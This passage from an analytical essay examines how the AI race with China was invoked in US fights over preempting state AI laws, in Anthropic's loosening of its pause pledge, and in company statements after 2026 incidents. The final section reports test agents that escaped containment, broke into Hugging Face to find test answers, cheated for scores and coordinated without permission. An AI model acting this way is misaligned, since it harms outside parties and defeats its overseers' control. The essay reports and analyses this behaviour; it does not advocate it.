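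The order creates a task force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also tells the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and it makes states that have them ineligible for part of the BEAD broadband money. Five months earlier, the Senate had voted down an attempt to tie broadband money to state AI laws. Trump also ordered his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws but leave alone those on child safety, data centers and the state's own use of AI. The child safety exemption addressed Blackburn's first objection to the Senate measure.

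At the signing, Trump said there was "only going to be one winner" and that investment would be impossible if companies needed 50 approvals from 50 states, while companies in China had a single place to go, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). He added that Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, did not face similar restraints, as News From The States reports. A witness at the Senate hearing on election deepfakes had cited China's state control as a model to avoid, but Trump treated it as an advantage to match.

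The word "approvals" was also misleading for most of what the states were doing. *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes state laws that limited the collection of some personal information and required companies to be more transparent. Such duties can be costly, but they don't require companies to get permission before releasing a product.

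The president had accepted the race claim in the fullest sense, by repeating it as his own and granting as much of the request as his powers allowed. As with the Action Plan, it is hard to say who persuaded whom, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reports that the order followed months of lobbying by OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. David Sacks, the White House adviser who championed the order, is a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments.

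### What happened to the order

An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself cancel a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this argument within days in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). He also disputed the middle step of the claim, writing that there was no evidence that AI companies could not comply with existing state laws.

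Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order and that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to it. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but by May the Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws and two related proceedings at other agencies had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that federal law implicitly overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC answered that the commission has no such power.

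The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's law. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced it, and Governor Jared Polis signed a version on 14 May that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is the clearest case of a state retreating while under federal pressure. Polis, a Democrat, had supported a federal moratorium of two to four years in 2025, so he may have needed little pressure to sign. At the end of November 2026, neither the task force nor the commission's theory had led to a court ruling.

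Other states kept passing AI laws. New York's governor signed a frontier safety law the same month that Trump signed his order, and Illinois has one as well. In Connecticut, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill because it would create "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. Republican-led Texas also has an AI law, passed with votes from both parties. It requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose when they use AI with consumers, and it bans AI that encourages suicide or crime, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

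### Federal bills that ask for more in return

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework, and Sacks again said that fifty state regimes would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". He had more to offer than in 2025, because the framework dealt with children's safety and electricity costs and let states keep their general consumer laws. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors preemption, told AP that it read like "an attempt to build a larger tent". Blackburn called it a roadmap. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, said it did not hold AI companies accountable.

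Republican leaders hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. The more substantial effort came from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, who published a 269-page draft in June and later split it into eleven bills. The FRONTIER Act, a separate measure with the draft's main safety rules, followed in July and covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the package had reached the House floor by mid-September.

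The proposals differ in what states would lose and in what companies would have to do in exchange.

| Proposal | What states could not do | Duties on AI developers | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Enforce laws regulating AI, for ten years | None | Hendrix |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Regulate AI development, or penalize developers for what others do with their products | Few; existing agencies would remain in charge | Los Angeles Times; National Law Review |
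| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Regulate how companies build models, for three years | Published safety plans, audits every six months, disclosure of risks before release | Broadband Breakfast |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Add new duties on transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting | Public information, risk plans, incident reports, independent review | Saxena; Broadband Breakfast |
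| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Keep rules weaker than the federal ones | Wider incident reporting, plus disclosure and audits when AI helps to build new models | Broadband Breakfast; Lau and colleagues |

Except for the framework's vague duties, each proposal in the table would require more of companies than the one before it and take less authority from the states. The race claim stayed much the same throughout, so the growing concessions suggest that sponsors had found it insufficient to win preemption by itself.

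OpenAI moved in the same direction and in September 2026 called for mandatory national safety rules, which the 2025 moratorium had lacked. This is consistent with the position in Kwon's letter that regulation belonged in Washington. It leaves open whether a state may go further than the national rules, and Congress is now debating that question.

Two large technology trade associations supported Obernolte and Trahan's draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected to its preemption clause, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Some Democrats who work on AI policy, including Ted Lieu, who had led the House's AI task force with Obernolte, said the draft could not be the basis for a productive dialogue.

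### The next Congress

The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changed the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause to a floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the change.

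A federal floor does not answer the patchwork claim, because companies would still face several sets of rules if California and New York each went beyond it in their own way. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether the country would have "a harmonized national approach or not". His best example, reported in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, was state laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it. That conflict is real, but it concerns online services in general and would not obviously slow a laboratory training a new model. CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 rests on its own assumptions about how fast companies adopt AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade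 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Broad preemption without strong federal duties therefore looks unlikely in the next two years. A strict federal law is not assured either. The Democrats have 56 senators, four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills, and are far from the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers have not agreed on preemption and that Trump still resists anything that might hinder the industry. Some Republicans support tighter rules, so a compromise is possible.

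Meanwhile the states have room to act. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments. Each new state law adds to the patchwork and gives more officials a law of their own to defend. For supporters of preemption, "the longer you wait, the harder it gets", says Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

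### Different expectations or different interests?

One explanation of the split is that the White House and the states had different background expectations, so the same claim sounded obvious to one and thin to the other. But there is only poor evidence that federal officials took the race with China for granted and state officials did not. Cantwell took the race for granted and still fought the moratorium. Newsom left China out of his veto message but never denied that there was a race, and few opponents of the moratorium denied it.

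Obernolte defended the ten-year pause on state AI laws by saying that "no one wants this to go on for ten years", because Congress would "get its act together" and pass a national law. This argument could persuade only listeners who expected Congress to follow through. Blackburn expected that it would not, as did Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in California's Assembly, who predicted a decade-long vacuum. Hawley and Blumenthal had said much the same about social media in 2023. In Scott and Lyman's terms, these listeners found the promise of a federal law unreasonable.

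The other explanation is that state officials defend their own authority, and the companies would rather deal with one light-touch regulator than with fifty. These interests explain the 2025 coalition better than party affiliation does. Seventeen Republican governors opposed a measure that their president wanted, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, still opposes broad preemption. He also uses the usual appeal to speed to argue against the proposed freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, meaning that states could not respond to new risks in that time.

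However, this explanation is hard to refute because interests are easy to find after the fact. Polis favored limiting the power of governors while he was one, but one can say he wanted relief from a troublesome law he had signed. Changes of position are more informative. Trahan accepted a three-year freeze on state rules for AI development in June, when Republicans ran the House, and replaced preemption with a federal floor about two weeks after her party won it. The simplest explanation is that her bargaining position had improved, although the AI incidents of the summer may also have changed her view of what the law had to do.

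Interests thus seem to explain who took which side. Expectations about Congress explain the form of the objection and why it could unite Blackburn with Markey. A federal law with serious duties would help separate the two explanations. If state officials objected because they expected Congress to do nothing, many of them should accept preemption once it has acted, but if they were protecting their authority, they should keep resisting. Fiefia's position is in between, since he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

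## Safety pledges that companies loosened because of competitors

Companies have cited the race to oppose state laws, and they also give it as one reason for loosening safety rules they wrote for themselves. Scott and Lyman's theory closely fits this second use, because the company sets an expectation, departs from it and then explains why. The main example is Anthropic, which promised in 2023 to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models, and dropped that promise in February 2026.

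### The promise and its exceptions

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. That year's models were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Each level had its own security and release measures. Anthropic committed to pausing the development of more capable models, or delaying their release, whenever it could not comply with the measures for the next level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause or delay "perhaps the most notable aspect"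 of the policy.

When Anthropic made the promise, it rejected in advance the excuse that competitors were doing the same. In a footnote, it said it would measure a model's risk against a baseline that left out other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". If other models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic allowed one exception. If a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially after consulting governments.

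Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, contained a much wider exception. Its opening still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But under footnote 17, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. The footnote's reasoning was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the risk. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 footnote had ruled out lowering Anthropic's standard because of other companies' models.

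### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved it unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarizes a report in TIME. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take whatever others do from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. For AI that could automate research, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal the model and use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, centralized records of its AI development and more testing.

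A commitment to delay survives in an appendix about competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that its risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it can |
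| A competitor has a clearly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. Yet Anthropic considers it likely that some developers will continue without strong safeguards, and it wrote the new policy to prepare for that. Uncertainty about competitors also makes delay less likely, because the commitments require clear or strong evidence, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

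Anthropic did take on new duties to explain itself. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it concludes that industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly on the ground that competitors pose the risk anyway, it must:

- compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors;
- explain how that comparison affected its decision;
- describe the benefits of continuing;
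- say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument about competitors plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about the policy, must both approve the report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to cite competitors vaguely, but they don't limit how much risk it may accept.

### Four explanations

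Anthropic and its staff explained the change in several ways, which do not fully agree. The policy describes a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a justification because it says that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it could not claim that a careless rival had already forced it to act. The passage also works as a disclaimer, preparing readers for a later decision to go ahead with a risky model.

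In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) came closer to an excuse. It named three difficulties, mostly outside its control:

- Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but longer studies had not shown that the risk was high.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, and Washington was giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
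- It might be impossible for one company to meet the requirements at higher safety levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also wrote that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, so its claim of impossibility applies only to levels it had not yet reached. The political difficulty connects this case with the earlier ones, because officials had adopted the race claim as a reason to regulate less, and Anthropic cited the resulting lack of regulation as a reason to weaken its commitments.

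Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reports. He added that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Someone who heard only the second remark might think that competitors had already made the old promise unworkable, which is a stronger claim than any in the policy.

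Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the work on the new version, gave the fullest defense in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online post in which he spoke for himself. His defense was a justification in the strict sense. He wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year and took significant responsibility for it. He said the main reason was to correct design flaws in the old policy, and denied that high risk from current systems or any recent discovery that regulation was unlikely had prompted it.

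Karnofsky also wrote, "I don't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem". That is hard to reconcile with the official explanation, and with Anthropic's recommendation that third parties oversee all relevant developers, since common oversight is a remedy for coordination problems. He did not find it plausible that the rest of the industry would slow down if Anthropic did.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

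OpenAI had added a similar exception to its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The exception lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

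Google DeepMind makes a broader reservation in its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommends some measures to the whole industry, since they do society little good unless all relevant developers take them. Its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

Both clauses are disclaimers, because the companies wrote them before any particular breach. In its clause, OpenAI justifies a lower standard in advance by saying it would do no meaningful extra harm. DeepMind's clause is closer to an excuse, because it implies that one company's restraint would be futile.

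Some of the clauses are also easier for outsiders to check than others. OpenAI has to point to something a competitor did, which others can investigate. Anthropic's 2025 footnote also referred to a competitor's conduct, but it is harder to verify that a competitor is "on track" to pass a threshold than that it has released something. Since February 2026, Anthropic has been able to go ahead without meeting its industry-wide recommendations, and without pointing to any event, unless it clearly leads or all its serious competitors are demonstrably careful.

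### How audiences responded

Journalists reported the reason without accepting it. Futurism suggested that Anthropic might be heading down the same path as its rivals and said its leadership now saw the old promise as a chain around the company's foot. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* paraphrased the reason as the futility of being the only company explicitly committed to safety, which treats the policy's justification as an excuse. It also said Anthropic was "inevitably" presenting the change as good for safety. This kind of suspicion about motive weakened explanations in Robison's experiments.

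Competitors had less reason to object. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Their agreement is weak evidence for the claim, since both benefit if people believe it.

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described what the promise had meant to outsiders. If Anthropic's people believed that their tools had outrun their ability to control them, "they would stop building them", she said, as quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*. Karnofsky admitted that it had been easy to think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause on its own, and that Anthropic was responsible for that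 impression. He expected some readers to be upset and thought many others would reluctantly agree.

The employees on record are mainly those who wrote the change, so Kaplan's and Karnofsky's support is weak evidence of what the rest of the staff thought. The clearest practical sign of tolerance came from investors, who have since put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion. But they may have ignored the safety policy or welcomed the change for commercial reasons.

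According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, safety frameworks like Anthropic's had already become a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its published framework to justify the change publicly within 30 days, but it does not require the framework to include a promise to pause. Anthropic also complies with SB 53 through a separate document. It could therefore drop its promise to pause without any regulator's approval.

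### Should the promise have held?

The best defense of the revision makes claims about both consequences and honesty. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point. He saw no plausible way to achieve that protection in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's products so severely that the effect would be similar. He also doubted that a pause would alert the world to the risks. Anthropic could not yet prove that they were high, and he thought people would probably accuse it of crying wolf.

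Anthropic presented changing the promise as better than keeping it only on paper. It wrote that it could have defined the higher safety levels in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Karnofsky added that the old rules were putting distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments. People who must stop work if a model crosses a line have an incentive to conclude that it hasn't.

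The strongest objection is that the promise was supposed to hold under competition. A company would not need a promise to make it pause if pausing had no downside. In 2023 Anthropic foresaw a race to the bottom, refused to let competitors' models set its standard, and committed to saving money for a pause, so it can hardly claim that competition surprised it.

Karnofsky replies, correctly, that Anthropic could always revise the policy, since Version 1.0 contained a formal process for updates. But Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental, and the only substantial loosening it described was the emergency response to a reckless bad actor. Anthropic did not claim such an emergency in 2026. By then footnote 17 had widened the exception, but it still required a competitor to act dangerously first.

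The objection works more clearly against the excuse than against the justification, because someone can foresee a difficulty, promise to bear it, and later discover that keeping the promise would harm other people. Whether that happened here depends on what Anthropic's restraint achieved, and its own evidence is mixed. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build better safeguards and encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, which counts against the idea that one company's commitments are futile. Karnofsky accepts much of this record but argues that the benefits came from publicly stated goals, which companies are embarrassed to miss, and did not require ironclad commitments.

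Karnofsky also helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, together with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's first post on them proposed an escape clause for a company whose competitors rushed ahead. The company would first exhaust other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks the clause was written with too much confidence that tests would clearly reveal danger. Without such a declaration, though, it is harder for outsiders to notice when a company has set aside a safety standard because of competition.

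### Later changes in 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), readers had pointed out unclear passages in version 3.0, and in version 3.1, of 2 April, the company stated more clearly that it could pause whenever it thought fit. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, Anthropic said it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the competitor commitments do not cover. The competitor commitments stayed the same. Anthropic paused some work that summer after incidents involving its models, but outsiders cannot hold the company to pausing where it is only free to do so.

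Anthropic strengthened one check on its risk reports and weakened another. Version 3.2, in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 entitled at least 200 employees to see a completely unredacted report, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic attributed this change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Under version 3.0, employees with access to the full report were supposed to be able to object if the public version left out too much.

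Anthropic also redefined "highly capable", the term that decides when its commitments to delay can apply. In February the term meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, a model would qualify if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress as a whole doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly included automated research. Anthropic specified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed. Anthropic could therefore depend heavily on AI to maintain its pace without triggering a commitment to delay, even if it were clearly ahead, as long as its models could not replace its whole research staff.

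## What companies said after the AI incidents of 2026

When Anthropic loosened its pledge in February 2026, it described a careless rival as a danger that had not yet arisen. By that summer, AI companies had to explain actual break-ins. OpenAI published technical and organizational causes and did not blame pressure to keep up with competitors. Competition was instead cited as a reason for all companies to slow down.

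### The break-ins and their explanations

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had turned off some safeguards and meant to keep the models off the internet. The *agents*, models that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision, got online anyway. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible, five days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

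Anthropic disclosed its own cases at the end of that month. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, attributed them to misconfigured evaluations. Another incident involved access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. At a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's Jason Kwon called his company's response "not good enough".

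A company that blames a wrong setting or a contractor's mistake is saying the incident was an accident. By October, after several such incidents, that argument was hard to make convincingly.

In its July statement, OpenAI went beyond calling the incident an accident. It wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal and had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. It said it had left safeguards off on purpose because the test was supposed to measure the most the models could do. It also announced stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity", offering delay as evidence of good faith, although its 2025 submission to the White House had treated delay as a threat to the country's lead.

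OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, was more candid. It identified four patterns behind the break-in: the agents cheated to raise their scores, kept going on tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI also published some of the agents' written reasoning. One agent had noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued, which makes the claim that the break-in was an accident less convincing.

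In its August statement, OpenAI said that one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what the board was or why it mattered. In effect, OpenAI was claiming ignorance. That defense is harder for an organization to make than for a person, because some of its members did have the information. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took the less forgiving view that the company had "missed and failed to act on" the signs.

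People wanted to know how the agents got out and why nobody noticed for so long. Citing competition would have answered neither question unless the company also admitted that it had skimped on monitoring to save time. OpenAI also had a better defense, since the agents had escaped during a test it ran to learn how dangerous they were.

OpenAI does mention other developers in the August statement. It wrote that many models elsewhere, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable capabilities, and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. This presents the problem as industry-wide without saying that the industry caused it. Readers could take it as a useful warning or as a way of making one company's failure look like something everyone will face.

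Kwon's remark in Sydney was different. By saying "not good enough," Kwon admitted the fault without trying to minimize it, so the remark was neither an excuse nor a justification. Two years earlier, Kwon had cited competition with China in OpenAI's letter opposing California's SB 1047.

### Questions in New York

The New York City Council questioned several companies on 5 October in a ten-hour hearing with 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that Council Speaker Julie Menin said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the Council threatened to subpoena them. Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena but testified later that month. Menin called its testimony "simply unacceptable", according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing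 on SpaceXAI*. Smith and Asher expected organizations to explain themselves mainly to audiences with power over them, and here the Council had to show its power before the companies would testify.

Menin asked the companies to quantify the risk in the worst case. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said that she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent because none of those levels was "remotely acceptable". Her answer sounds responsible, but it raises a question that senators never quite asked Altman in 2023, which is why the company continues if a one percent chance is unacceptable and nobody can show that the chance is smaller.

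Menin came close to asking it. Altman had just told Politico that the world should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers, and she asked the executives why the public should agree to that. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that they called safety protocols important and the risk of catastrophe unacceptable. Dwyer then said that OpenAI wanted to get the technology "into the hands of as many people as possible" so that they could benefit. Her justification rests on the technology's benefits, as Amodei's had in his opening statement to the Senate in July 2023, and does not depend on there being a rival. Of the executives, Google's Alice Friend came nearest to a national argument when she cited security concerns in support of a comprehensive federal framework.

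Menin brought up China, asking how to balance the development of the most advanced models against the technology race. An executive could have made good use of that question, but the reply that reporters picked up came from Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. "China is not our only potential adversary", he said. He thought there was a reasonably high chance that the United States was creating another at home by developing *misaligned* AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Turner accepted that the country was in a race but named a different opponent. In his view, getting ahead of China by building such a system would not count as winning.

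Menin did not accept what the companies told her. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that she called their failure to quantify the risk "troubling at best" and had rejected the idea that they would regulate themselves even before the hearing. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports that the Council was considering ten bills, including rewards for whistleblowers, a right for injured people to sue developers in some circumstances, and a "kill switch" for rogue systems. But the argument Menin rejected was mostly about benefits and good procedures. She treated the race with China as a real consideration, so the hearing is poor evidence that harm had discredited the race argument.

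### Competition as a reason to coordinate

While the companies were explaining the break-ins, many of their employees made a different argument about competition. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The number of signatories soon passed 1,300. Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them.

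Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem behind the statement as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back. A company in that position can truthfully say that it won't stop alone and also sincerely want somebody to make everyone stop. So the premise that companies had used to resist rules also supports asking for them.

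The signatories at first asked only for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Signing did not require them to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the statement in similarly conditional terms, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if development accelerated enough (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*).

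Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, Axios reports, and told a podcast that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. The pause shows that a company can slow down despite the race, but companies could still argue that they can stop only for weeks after an emergency, and cannot hold back for a year while others go on.

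Anthropic was already talking this way a month before the Hugging Face break-in. In a June report, it proposed that leading laboratories set up a way to slow or pause the training of their most advanced models together, under strict limits, according to a summary by Fudan University.

The older use of the race also continued. Anthropic had argued, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Willison notes that in late July Amodei was still warning that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the US. Amodei wanted a crackdown on *distillation*, the practice of training one model on another's output, which lets developers who are behind copy the leaders cheaply.

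### Amodei's essay and the replies

Writing in his own name on 12 September, Amodei argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said he had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and because a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a comparable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

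He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every leading company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. This is close to the opposite of scapegoating a rival, although it also lets Anthropic avoid dwelling on its own cases.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its employees, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this whatever others did.
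2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The order follows from the race claim. A company can take a step alone if it loses little ground to competitors by doing so. If it would lose more, it needs the other companies to take the step too, and when the competitors are abroad, it needs their governments to cooperate. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone on the ground that pausing alone would not help. Amodei was now asking for a collective pause.

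He also explained why he had not wanted this before. He wrote that in 2023 it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time from a pause, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Current models, he wrote, were a "gold mine" of such lessons, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument does not involve rivals, so if it is right, the companies were justified in refusing a pause in 2023 even if every competitor had agreed to one.

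But he still treated the race as a limit on slowing down, writing that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or put it in the hands of authoritarian powers. He thought pacing AI development was possible without giving up the American lead, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he paired pacing with restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

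Other executives supported the plan to different degrees. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Shortly before, he had told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposal.

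Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but interpreted it more narrowly. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would not have prevented the July break-in, because the model chiefly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

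Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the exception. He implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, September 2026). If one company can hold back a product by itself, coordination is less necessary than the other companies say, at least for delays of that size.

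Critics could suggest that Amodei had a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on speed tends to benefit whoever is ahead. Karpf's argument did not depend on Amodei being insincere, because it was about who should set the pace, and he concluded that the industry should not police itself. He and Amodei are closer on that question than the title implies, because two of Amodei's three steps need governments.

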